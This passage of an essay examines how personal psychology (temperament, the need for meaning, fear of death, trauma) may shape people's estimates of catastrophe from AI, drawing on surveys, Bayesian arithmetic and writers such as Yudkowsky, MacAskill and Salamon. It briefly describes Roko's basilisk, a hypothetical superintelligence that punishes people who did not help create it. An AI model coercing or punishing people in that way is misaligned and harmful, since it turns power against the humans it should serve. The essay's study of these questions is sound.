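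Yudkowsky wrote these posts about a decade after the mistakes, when he held nearly the opposite view, and people who have changed sides tend to remember their old selves as more foolish than they were. He warns that he does not trust his own reconstruction. He also declines to blame his upbringing. Pournelle had repeatedly written that a space traveller who seals a pressure suit carelessly just once will die, and a more cautious child might have finished the book worried, but Yudkowsky thinks the lessons he took from it depended on his own personality.

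*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a dramatic and confident belief about technology has guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that the older beliefs were wrong. His 2008 posts contain a partial reply, since he presents his early errors as the reason he later demanded more rigour of himself. His record is a fair reason not to accept his risk estimate on trust. But it can't show whether his present arguments are wrong, and his best-known early mistake was to underestimate the risk from AI.

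### Believing something without feeling it

Experience can also change how strongly a person feels a belief they already hold. Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov discussed this in a dialogue published in 2023. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety and also researches AI governance. Both expect the worst from AI, and they concede in their introduction that this makes it easier for them to spot optimists' excuses than their own side's.

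Ivanov lived in Russia before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As troops gathered and Vladimir Putin made threats, Ivanov's friends called it political pressure, and he recalls that even Putin's supporters could not imagine a war. The only people he knew who predicted one were people everyone thought odd. A couple of days before the invasion, he began to accept that it was possible, but he felt nothing. When it came, the shock was among the strongest emotions of his life. He suspects that many people who work on AI risk can similarly follow the argument for catastrophe without really being moved by it.

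Meindertsma describes thinking a great deal about AI safety for seven years without ever feeling afraid. He chose not to work on it during that time, which he now regrets. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he deliberately pictured how AI could go wrong in his own life. He cried every few days for about two months. He likens the experience to the grief of someone who learns that they have a fatal disease.

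Anyone could reasonably have changed their estimate because of GPT-4, which was evidence about how fast AI was improving. The mental pictures were not evidence, and psychologists have long known that imagining an event vividly tends to make it seem more likely. But Meindertsma already believed the danger was serious, so his seven calm years were arguably the stranger response. The pictures may have made his feelings match a belief he had reached by argument. If so, they changed what he did about the risk without necessarily distorting his estimate of it.

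To explain why most people resist the idea, he also proposes that people resist a new belief more when it would disturb more of their other beliefs and habits, and less when they can see something to do about it. If he is right, two equally informed people could disagree about extinction because one has a way to help and the other feels powerless, a difference that has nothing to do with how large the risk is.

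Ivanov's attention to AI risk varied a lot while the evidence stayed the same. He had panic attacks in 2022 after a Google engineer claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was conscious, and he found his technical friends' reassurances weak. In 2023 he was too ill to work for a couple of months and noticed that he was thinking about AI risk much less. He calls himself an anxious person and says he might feel less urge to act if he were calmer.

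### Frenkel on what AI researchers don't know about themselves

In *AI Safety* (2018), the mathematician Edward Frenkel argues that researchers' unexamined fears and private convictions are themselves a safety problem. He starts with Germanwings flight 9525, where every safety rule depended on the good faith of the person at the controls. In March 2015 the co-pilot, who had hidden his treatment for suicidal tendencies from the airline, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

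Frenkel then imagines someone in charge of an AI system's safety who secretly believes that humans are hopelessly flawed and exist only to create a superior race of robots. This person might sabotage the safeguards without guilt, believing it an evolutionary duty. Frenkel calls such convictions personal "metaphysical ideas" and notes that respected AI researchers discuss this one in particular openly. Psychological testing would not reliably catch such a person, just as it failed to stop the co-pilot, so he wants researchers to learn what drives them.

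The rest of the essay is about his own life. In 1984, at 16, he applied to study mathematics at Moscow State University, which was secretly rejecting applicants with Jewish-sounding names. Two examiners questioned him for more than four hours and failed him. He became a mathematician anyway, and for 30 years told himself that the experience had not affected him. He now believes that he had cut himself off from the pain, a defence that psychologists call dissociation, and that this left him mistrustful, afraid of uncertainty and constantly seeking control. Once he faced the memory, nearly all his earlier theories about humanity, AI and consciousness seemed to him naive, the product of a "frightened ego". He proposes courses on trauma in computer science degrees, voluntary access to therapists, and conferences where researchers feel safe telling such stories.

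The aviation example supports the modest point that safeguards are only as reliable as the people who run them, which can be true without the theory of hidden trauma. Someone could conclude through ordinary philosophical argument that artificial minds matter as much as human ones and that it would be acceptable for them to replace humans. Meindertsma regards that view as a way of coping with the danger, but a person who holds it for moral reasons could give an accurate p(doom) and not mind the outcome. An employer would learn more about such a person by asking about their values than about their childhood.

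Frenkel's account of dissociation is harder to assess. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people can repress traumatic memories. Frenkel's claim about himself is milder, since he remembered every detail of the exam and had lost only the feeling. As a general theory of AI researchers, though, his account risks being impossible to disprove, because a researcher who reports a happy childhood might be dissociating, while a report of a painful one would count as confirmation. Frenkel also doesn't name a belief about AI that the exam had distorted, so a reader can't check whether his later views are more accurate or only more comfortable.

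### Who joins the field

People's pasts could shape the field by affecting who enters it, even if they never biased anyone's judgment. Suppose 1,000 capable graduates read the case for AI risk, and 200 of them are anxious by temperament. The anxious graduates put p(doom) at 30% on average and the others put it at 10%, so the average for the whole group is 14%. If 10% of the anxious graduates and 3% of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 20 anxious people and 24 calmer ones, with an average p(doom) of about 19%. Outsiders who take the field's average as expert opinion would be relying on a number that partly reflects who chose to join.

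Meindertsma suspects that the field tends to attract calm people. He thinks people conclude that AI could end humanity only if they can play with frightening ideas without feeling bad, and that the same ability keeps them from taking the conclusion to heart. Ivanov, a therapist, says that most of his clients from AI safety are anxious about existential risk, but people who see a therapist are not a random sample of the field.

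In spring 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, recruited about 125 alignment researchers for a survey of personality and values (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It found almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The donations came to $3,720, which implies that 93 people qualified. Most respondents were under 30 and 84% were men. They filled in established questionnaires on moral values, self-control, willingness to take risks and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel worry, distress and other negative emotions).

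The AI safety researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on every personality trait except agreeableness, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety.

Despite their higher neuroticism, the respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before human-level AI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be, and those who led organisations were very optimistic by temperament. The company also used the questionnaires to predict people's opinions on alignment better than chance. The most useful predictor of support for pausing or drastically slowing AI was a moral view, how much a person valued liberty. Because the analysis covered many traits and opinions but few people, some of these patterns may not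 recur in another sample.

A reader of AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company's longer write-up, doubted that the sample was representative. The reader had given up on the questionnaire because it was too long, and expected busy senior researchers to do the same, leaving mostly junior people. AE Studio replied that respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, that about 80% had funding for their work, and that about 75% had done it for more than a year. The reply shows that most respondents were real researchers, but not that they were representative, since one employee was enough to put an organisation on the list.

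### Why another survey found the opposite

In 2018, about 1,500 effective altruists took a short personality test as part of a community survey. The men scored lower on neuroticism than men of the same age in the general public. For men in their twenties and thirties, the difference was modest but not trivial, at between a third and two-fifths of a standard deviation.

AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, and they too scored higher on neuroticism than the general population. This conflicts with the other survey of effective altruists, so the results don't establish that effective altruists are calmer than alignment researchers.

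Changes in the community are an unlikely explanation, since its mix of ages and sexes barely shifted between 2018 and 2024. AE Studio accepted only effective altruists who spent at least five hours a week on a cause, but greater commitment also seems an unlikely explanation, because the 2018 respondents who volunteered for more than five hours a week were, if anything, slightly less neurotic than the rest.

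The comparison groups probably matter more. The 2018 analysis compared men with men and women with women, within age bands. AE Studio took its "general population" from the paper that had tested the questionnaire it used, and that paper's sample appears to have come only from Brazil. The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. The 2018 respondents averaged 3.1 out of 7 on neuroticism, which would be high compared with a group averaging 2.8 and low compared with one averaging 3.5. Women tend to score higher than men, so a sample that is 84% male should score lower than a mixed population, but young adults tend to score higher than older ones, which would raise the average of a young sample.

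The questionnaires also differed. The 2018 survey measured neuroticism with only two items, one about being anxious and easily upset and the other about being calm and emotionally stable. A longer scale can also measure moodiness or self-doubt, and the same person might score differently on those.

For effective altruists in general, the 2018 result is more trustworthy because its sample was larger and its comparison fairer. AE Studio's result for alignment researchers could still be right, but it rests on a small volunteer sample and a doubtful comparison. Even a sound result would not show the cause, because working on the risk of human extinction every day might make a calm person anxious. A large effect of that kind is less likely because adult personality is fairly stable, but only a study that tested people before they joined the field could rule it out or confirm it.

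The 2018 data also allow a more direct test of whether temperament steers people towards AI risk. Personality had little to do with which causes effective altruists favoured, and neuroticism showed no link after controls for age and sex. If anxiety drew people to AI risk, the more neurotic should have been keener on reducing existential risks than on fighting poverty. With the same controls, people gave slightly more priority to AI and other long-term risks if they felt less concern for the unfortunate, were less inclined to imagine themselves in someone else's place, or spent less time comparing options before a decision. But everyone in the sample had already joined effective altruism, so the data can't show what drew them to it.

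Among the general public, temperament seems to be related to views of AI. Guingrich and Graziano found in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* that people who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI's effect on the world less favourably, while agreeable, sociable and technically minded people viewed it more favourably. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that the two researchers surveyed 402 US residents online in June 2023, half of whom first spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

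Guingrich and Graziano measured attitudes toward AI, and someone can dislike AI without thinking it will kill anyone. A correlation also can't show whether loneliness makes people wary of AI or whether something else, such as insecure work, causes both. The results are a poor guide to alignment researchers in particular, because these researchers are far more familiar with technology than most people, and participants who were more familiar with technology tended to have a better opinion of AI.

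### When experience is evidence

Ivanov lived through a disaster that nearly everyone around him had called unthinkable. The experience may have distorted his judgment, taught him something about disasters that luckier people have not learned, or both. Some arithmetic helps to separate the two effects.

Suppose someone would put p(doom) at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, based on the arguments alone. None of their sensible friends is worried, which should lower that estimate. They think there is a 90% chance that their friends would be this calm if no disaster were coming, and a 30% chance if one were. The Bayes factor is 30/90, or one third, so their odds fall to 1 to 12, a p(doom) of about 8%.

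Now suppose this person lives through the invasion, as Ivanov did. They learn that sensible people can stay calm right up to a catastrophe, and they raise the 30% to 60%. The factor becomes two thirds, and their p(doom) rises to about 14%. Their reasoning is sound, because they now have reason to find their friends' calm less reassuring. But one war is a single case, and a more cautious person might raise the 30% only to 40%, for a p(doom) of 10%.

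Suppose instead that the memory is so painful that whenever friends shrug off AI risk, this person is reminded of the friends who shrugged off the war, and counts their calm as evidence of danger, with a factor of 2. Their p(doom) becomes 33%. Living through the war can justify ignoring other people's calm, but no number of invasions could justify a factor of 2, because people are also calm when nothing is about to happen. Even if everyone were always calm before a disaster, the factor would be only 100/90, or about 1.1, and the p(doom) about 22%.

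Ivanov also knows from experience what a newspaper reader would not. His friends' confidence was sincere, and he himself felt no fear two days before the war, even though he could see that it might come. Anyone who takes their own lack of dread as a sign that AI is safe could learn from this.

But he happened to live through a warning that came true. Yudkowsky grew up on stories of warnings that had failed, such as predictions of famines that never came. Those failures were real evidence, but he mistakenly applied them to a technology unlike any that the earlier warnings had been about. Someone who reasons from the invasion of Ukraine to AI stretches their evidence in a similar way. A fair count would have to include the predicted invasions, famines and epidemics that few people remember because they never happened.

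## The need for meaning

A belief that catastrophe is coming can frighten a person and still give their life meaning. A web developer might become convinced that AI may end humanity within ten years and that only a few thousand people are trying to prevent it, and quit her job to build software for testing AI models. She now sees herself as living at a decisive moment in history and doing work that may help humanity survive, and she and her colleagues share a story whose ending nobody knows. She would have this sense of meaning whether or not she was right about the risk. The same is true of someone who joins a frontier lab expecting AI to cure most diseases, since that person also sees themselves as living just before a turning point and helping to bring it about.

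If a researcher's judgment is affected by her wish for a life of important work, she should find it convincing that AI will transform the world soon, because nobody's work today would be decisive if that happened in 2150. She should also like the idea that few people are working on the problem and that small groups have changed history. She should be less drawn to the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, while courts and regulators adjust to it, even if she can't find a flaw in it.

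She should also prefer a p(doom) that is high but not close to 100%. Suppose her work could multiply the odds of catastrophe by 0.99. The probability then falls by about 0.01 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is her starting estimate. That is 0.01 percentage points if *p* is 1%, 0.09 if 10%, 0.25 if 50%, and 0.01 if 99%. Someone who mainly wants to matter should therefore dislike the argument that doom is certain about as much as the argument that it is impossible, so the need for meaning is a poor explanation for estimates of 99%.

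An unbiased person would also go where work matters most, so the developer's career change doesn't show whether she is biased. A better test would be her response to an argument that the risk is as high as she thinks but only heads of state can reduce it. If she cares only about the size of the risk, she has no special reason to look for flaws in the argument.

### How far the comparison with religion goes

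Critics sometimes call belief in an AI catastrophe, or an AI paradise, a secular religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, develops the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008). He finds three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) applies the comparison mainly to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first two columns below follow his account, and the third extends it to people who expect extinction.

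| | Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | People who expect extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget, and mortal | Companies are building machines that nobody can control |
| What ends it | God, soon | Technological evolution, soon | AI, perhaps soon |
| Is the outcome fixed? | Yes, by God's plan | Yes, progress is inevitable | Usually not, and many campaign to prevent it |
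| What follows | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual paradise | No human future |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic ones | Machines that hold uploaded minds | None |
| The dead | Rise again | Return as simulated copies | Stay dead |

Moravec and Kurzweil fit Geraci's account well, and he notes that Kurzweil openly calls the project a "spiritual quest". People who expect extinction fit it badly, because their forecast lacks the consolation. In a book extract that ThePrint published, Geraci argues that most "apocalyptic" films are really "eschatological" because they show the end of this world without the better one that believers expect to resolve their alienation. By that standard, a forecast of extinction isn't apocalyptic either.

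Many people who fear extinction from AI also think that AI could bring an extraordinarily good future if alignment succeeds. They see these outcomes as alternatives and believe human effort will decide between them. Ancient believers in an apocalypse also expected both catastrophe and paradise, but as parts of one sequence, and they could prepare for God's kingdom but not prevent it.

Geraci also attributes the resemblance to culture rather than personal needs. The writers he studied almost all reject God, but they live in societies full of Jewish and Christian ideas about salvation. In Japan, where Shinto tradition attributes spiritual power to both natural and manufactured things, people have welcomed robots in a different way, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots. If Geraci is right, Western writers got the shape of their story from their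 culture, and they could have done so without any unusual need for meaning.

The anthropologist Beth Singler extended the comparison to people who feel dread. She contrasted "existential hope", which she observed at a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, with "existential despair", which she studied on LessWrong. One speaker at the conference told an audience of mostly young academics that publishing articles was not enough and that they must help end suffering. When Singler suggested that the group's search for an ultimate basis of goodness sounded like theology, its members strongly denied it.

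Her main example of despair is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong member posted in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, writing that the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Forum members themselves drew religious parallels, some to Sunday school and others to Pascal's wager, the argument that the stakes of heaven and hell make it prudent to believe in God.

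The basilisk is a strange case to generalise from, since it gives people a reason to speed up AI development, while most people who fear extinction want to slow it down or make it safer. Singler's wider point is that prophecies judge the present and call people to act, which is also true of a doctor's warning about smoking. The comparison is therefore too broad to distinguish a religious prediction from a secular one backed by good evidence.

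### Amodei's warning, and a survey of the apocalypse

Some people in the field worry about the resemblance too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thinks that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. He says they borrowed the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. In a footnote, he applies the same criticism to prophecies of salvation. (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January 2026.)

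The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is trying to look like the sensible middle between two sides that are not equally at fault, and that this punishes people for speaking plainly. Amodei's own prose has some grandeur too. His essay opens with a scene from a science fiction film and describes AI as a rite of passage that will test who we are as a species.

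His argument depends little on the label "quasi-religious." His better case against inevitable doom is technical. He says that predictions of inevitable doom treat a vague argument about incentives as proof and wrongly assume that AI systems will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they train on. People can check that claim by studying models, and they would need to do so whatever motivates those who predict doom.

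Psychologists have recently measured beliefs about the end of the world directly. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Matthew Billet and three colleagues developed a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, through six pilot studies with 2,079 participants. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults from five religious groups and to nonreligious people. The scale has five dimensions:

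- how close the end feels
- whether humans will cause it
- whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal control someone feels over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that about a third of the Americans surveyed thought the world would end in their lifetime. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk and said how severe it seemed, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, including martial law and spending a huge share of the national budget.

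In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support such measures. These links remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism and conspiratorial thinking. The paper presents the result as a challenge to the older idea that people who expect the end stop caring about the future.

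Billet told DW for *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who believe that they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow can tolerate threats that distress others. Participants who thought the end would be good did tolerate more risk, but they also supported more extreme action to counter that risk, which the researchers found puzzling.

The study provides little evidence about AI researchers. Its participants were 50 years old on average, and none were chosen for their work on AI. Only about a fifth would have read about technological risks, a category that combined AI with disinformation. Participants who agreed that the world will end in their lifetime may have been thinking of a comet or the Last Judgement, so their answers can't be treated as a p(doom). Nonreligious participants, the closest match to most of the AI safety community, thought the end was less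 near than religious participants did and did not see it as good. The study also can't show whether expecting the end makes people support drastic action or whether alarm about current threats makes the end feel near.

*Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) suggests a way to tell a belief that people enjoy from one that they act on. It cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide thought the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of these people took out large loans that they expected never to repay. The essay suggests that some people may enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way, but that the climate scientists who make them probably don't. People who leave good jobs to work on AI risk are acting on their belief, but meaning may still play a part, because a sacrifice for a cause can itself be a source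 of meaning. A decision to stop saving for retirement would be more telling, because it is unlikely to give anyone much sense of purpose.

### Defeating death

John David Pressman, who writes about AI and has criticised the way people use p(doom), argues that the rationalist community's underlying motive is to defeat death. In one of the community's best-loved works, a Harry Potter novel by Yudkowsky, a character imagines children in the far future crying when they learn that death once existed.

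As Pressman tells it, the community's essays and stories gradually left readers with only two possible futures. Either a friendly superintelligence arrives first and people live without hurry or death, or something inhuman wins and destroys everything they value. The idea that AI might rapidly improve itself was frightening but also gave them hope, because a small, clever group might build the friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. Progress then turned out to depend mostly on enormous amounts of computing power, which favoured large companies. The old plan looked hopeless, and people who had used it to hold off their fear of death had to face ordinary ageing again. On this account, part of what they call doom is losing the hope that they would escape ageing and death.

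The account explains why a merely decent future can sound like failure to someone who had hoped to live for a million years. But Pressman's evidence is mostly the community's own writing, which is better evidence of what its authors value than of why its readers hold their beliefs. The same motive could also lead people to play down the risk. A 60-year-old who wants AI to cure ageing has a strong motive to believe that AI is safe and that a pause would be deadly. Pressman replies that members who oppose building advanced AI still hold the dream and think they are protecting it. That may be true, but if the dream can lead people to favour either haste or delay, it doesn't predict which they will favour. A survey could at least check whether people who most want to live indefinitely give a higher or lower p(doom) than others who know the arguments equally well.

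Not everyone recognises themselves in such accounts. In a LessWrong discussion, one person who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity said that stories about saving the world did not appeal to them. They much preferred the idea of building new things, and were disappointed that their situation did not match that preference.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory. It holds that people know they will die, that this knowledge could overwhelm them, and that they control the fear by holding to a worldview that offers a kind of immortality. That immortality can be literal, as with a soul, or symbolic, as with a nation or a life's work that will outlast them. If the theory is right, reminding people of death should make them defend their worldview more fiercely.

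A well-known 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues seemed to confirm this. American students wrote about either their own death or a neutral topic, then judged two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly than the other students did. Many similar findings followed.

In 2022 a replication project, Many Labs 4, reported that it had repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and did not find the effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the method. Defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, replied that some laboratories had recruited too few people, and reported an effect in part of the data after excluding those laboratories. Another team then tried many rules for excluding data and found evidence against the effect under most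 of them. People may still cling to worldviews because they fear death, but the best-known laboratory evidence that they do is now weak.

Even if the theory were sound, it would not clearly predict belief in doom. Extinction would destroy symbolic immortality as well as lives, because nobody would be left to remember a person's work. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of how people react to predictions of humanity's end. People who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted such a prediction less than those who didn't. Thinking about symbolic immortality did not reduce resistance, and it made believers in a soul more resistant. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. If the findings carry over, such people should find a forecast of extinction unusually hard to accept, and fear of death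 would better explain dismissing the risk than believing in it.

### Living at the most important time

A person's wish to matter is easiest to satisfy if they live at the most important time in history. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history" and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, argued for being suspicious of the idea that we live at such a time in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which he later developed into a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

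MacAskill calls one time more influential than another if an extra unit of resources would do more good given to someone living at the first time than to someone living at the second. The comparison assumes that both people care about the long-run future and spend the resources directly instead of investing them.

He begins by estimating how many centuries civilisation might last. If it has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, the expected number of centuries to come is at least a million, and only one can be the most influential. Even if that century probably falls in the first tenth of the total, the chance that it is ours is about 1 in 100,000 before we consider any evidence.

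MacAskill thinks the claim to live at the most influential time is "fishy" in the same way as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order. Every order of a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, but a perfect one suggests that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, a flaw in one's reasoning would explain the claim better than luck. He gives three reasons to expect such a flaw. Present events are vivid, and people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles. People who want more action against extinction, himself included, also have a motive, because they would benefit if others thought the risk was high, even if it were low.

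The evidence would therefore have to be very strong. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000, whereas a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3. MacAskill also estimates the strength of the evidence from history. If only one of the past hundred centuries gave its inhabitants good reason to think they lived at the hinge, such reasons have a Bayes factor of about 100, which raises 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. He considers this estimate generous because the Reformation and the world wars must have seemed momentous to people at the time.

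He did not conclude that people should stop working to prevent extinction. The future may be so large that even a 0.1% chance of living at its most influential time would justify spending heavily to reduce the risks. His argument is more relevant to how much money to spend now and how much to save for future people who may know better how to use it.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the tiny starting probability depends on assuming that a vast future is coming. People who fear extinction don't assume this. Say there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million more follow. The chance that ours is the most influential century from now on is then:

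0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,000,001) ≈ 10%

It would be wrong to divide one by the expected number of centuries, which would give roughly 1 in 900,000. Mogensen adds that if we knew an enormous future lay ahead, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

This is a good reply to the figure of 1 in 100,000, but it helps the web developer less. Nearly all of the 10% comes from the case where our century is the most influential because no long future follows it. Her sense of purpose depends on the case where humanity survives, a vast future follows, and her generation's work made the difference. MacAskill clarified in 2020 that he was questioning this combined claim, which would still require a coincidence.

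Suspecting one's own reasoning is only one response to the coincidence. In *Doomsday rings twice* (2020), Mogensen considers the argument that the coincidence should make us more confident that humanity will end soon, since people in a short history are more likely to be among its most important. He thinks we can escape that conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future, though a campaigner looking for meaning would not welcome either answer.

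Others argue that the present is unusual because economic growth is unusually fast and can't continue at this rate indefinitely. According to *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, MacAskill replies that this would place the most important time somewhere in the next few thousand years, not necessarily today.

The evidence has also changed since 2019, when MacAskill could fairly describe the case as a set of informal arguments with little data behind them. Amodei now points to a decade of steady improvement in AI and reports that it writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next models. This doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. But if machines that surpass people arrive this century, it will be observably different from nearly every other century, and the coincidence will need less explaining. MacAskill's argument is still a good reason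 to ask for strong evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence when it comes.

### When ordinary meaning breaks down

Anna Salamon has seen belief in a coming transformation take meaning away from people, though all these accounts are based on the assumption that it gives them meaning. She helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, she draws on conversations over 12 years with somewhere in the low hundreds of people who were starting to take such scenarios seriously.

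Some people working on AI risk could no longer buy a hot cocoa without agonising over whether to spend the money on something important. Others went to the beach with friends because rest was on their to-do list, and found the conversation meaningless compared with what they thought was going to happen to everyone. People who had loved mathematics or history for their own sake lost interest because the subjects were not "AI risk relevant". They also stopped caring about their day jobs, doctoral programmes and partners' lives, and some wondered whether honesty still mattered.

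Salamon thinks this is similar to losing a childhood religion, but often more disruptive. A new atheist may briefly doubt that it is worth getting out of bed or caring about friends. Both are still worthwhile, but the person had learned to justify them through God and must now find other reasons. Similarly, someone whose reasons for honesty or leisure assumed a stable future has to work them out again. She also thinks some of the distress comes from facing one's own death and the death of everything one has been part of.

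She describes people who behaved more like they had lost a faith than found one, whereas critics usually treat belief in AI catastrophe as a new faith. It would be odd to adopt a belief for the sake of meaning and then find that friendship, work and rest had all become pointless.

Both accounts could be true of the same person at different times. Someone whose hobbies and friendships have stopped mattering to them may come to depend on AI risk for meaning, and evidence that the risk is small would then threaten all the meaning they have left. Valentine, who has also written about this community, describes a thrill as well as a collapse. Salamon worries that CFAR's efforts to help people think about strange ideas sometimes weakened habits, such as pursuing several goals at once and admitting when they don't know, that protect them from false ideas.

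Her evidence is limited to her own impressions of people who came to her or her workshops, probably including an unusual number in distress, and she has said that people often get over the confusion. But she also reports that many people told her they avoided thinking about such scenarios in case it destabilised them, and she suspects that some of them could have done useful alignment research. If so, the field has lost people because the belief would have taken too much meaning from their lives, and a survey of those who remain would overstate how much meaning the belief usually provides.

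## Fear, control and the wish for certainty

Fear kept some of the people Salamon met away from AI risk, but fear can also make it hard to think about anything else. Frightened people often want to feel that someone is in control, and those who can't may at least want to know how things will end. Fear, the wish for control and the wish for certainty could each lead someone to expect either catastrophe or safety.

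### Fear that keeps itself going

In a 2022 LessWrong post, Valentine, who had worked at CFAR, described one way that fear can hold a person's attention. He had lived in terror of an AI apocalypse in 2015 and 2016, and stopped only after a breakdown that brought him close to severe depression. In his account, the person has an emotional pain that is unrelated to AI and that they cannot bear to feel. The pain sets off a fight-or-flight response. Thinking hard about AI distracts the person from the pain and seems to explain their pounding heart. But the thinking turns up new reasons for alarm, and the pain remains, so the person soon needs the distraction again. Valentine compares this to alcoholism, in which drinking numbs a feeling without removing its cause.

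In this account, the relief comes from thinking, not from any particular conclusion. Someone caught in the loop would therefore be drawn to ideas that leave plenty to think about. Valentine suggests that the problem holds people's attention best when it always looks barely solvable and they keep suffering setbacks. Proof that AI was safe, or that nobody could do anything about the danger, would take the distraction away.

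His remedy is to notice when thoughts about AI return, pause for a few seconds to feel what is happening in the body, and then carry on. He says repeatedly that the arguments for AI risk may be correct, and that he is only explaining why some people can't stop thinking about them.

He also offers a test. If your body is reacting as if to an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, then you are not seeing reality accurately. One reader gave a counterexample in which you will die of thirst in a few days unless you find the five-digit code that opens a door. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second takes almost 28 hours, so you should start soon, though no single minute matters much. Another reader replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help you find the code. That is true, but a person can panic uselessly about a slow danger and still have estimated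 the risk correctly.

Some readers recognised themselves in the post. One said that it described how they used to live, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had used thinking about AI strategy as an escape, and found that learning to stop was an important step towards making progress on the problem. A third had gone through something similar over nuclear war and environmental collapse, long before AI seemed worth worrying about, and eventually traced it to a fear of dying. This fits Valentine's idea that the fear can be older than the thing it attaches to. But two people who expect catastrophe from AI said they had no such experience.

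Critics also objected that anyone could make the same diagnosis of any concern, even a baseball fan's devotion to a team. Valentine had invited this objection by writing that a reader's need to ask about "the real AI problem" came from the addiction. If objections count as confirmation, the theory is as hard to disprove as Frenkel's. Valentine later told a reader who did not recognise the experience that the post wasn't for them, and perhaps not for most people on the forum.

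That narrower claim is more plausible, but it requires a way to tell who is in the loop. One reader proposed listing a dozen signs that people could check for in themselves. Another proposed giving the same research problem to a frightened group and a calm group to see which made more progress. Either would be better evidence than a comment thread, where people with strong reactions are most likely to write.

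### Working while afraid

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly and that many rationalists live in a state of emergency, but disagreed that they must escape it before they can help. He expects that people still sorting out their emotions did almost all of the important work in history. Valentine replied that he didn't expect anyone to heal every trauma first. But he saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk until they had dealt with this particular trauma, or could at least reliably keep it from driving their decisions, a narrower claim that Ngo also rejected.

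Ngo compared "heal first, then work" to the belief that one must track and control every variable for AI to go well. In both cases, people put one demand ahead of everything else and can spend years trying to meet it. He acknowledges that his position is easier to defend for concrete research. Colleagues can check whether a frightened engineer's new safety test works, but they have much less to check her ten-year strategy against, and her fear could do more damage there. Ngo thinks rationalists spend far too much time on this kind of strategy.

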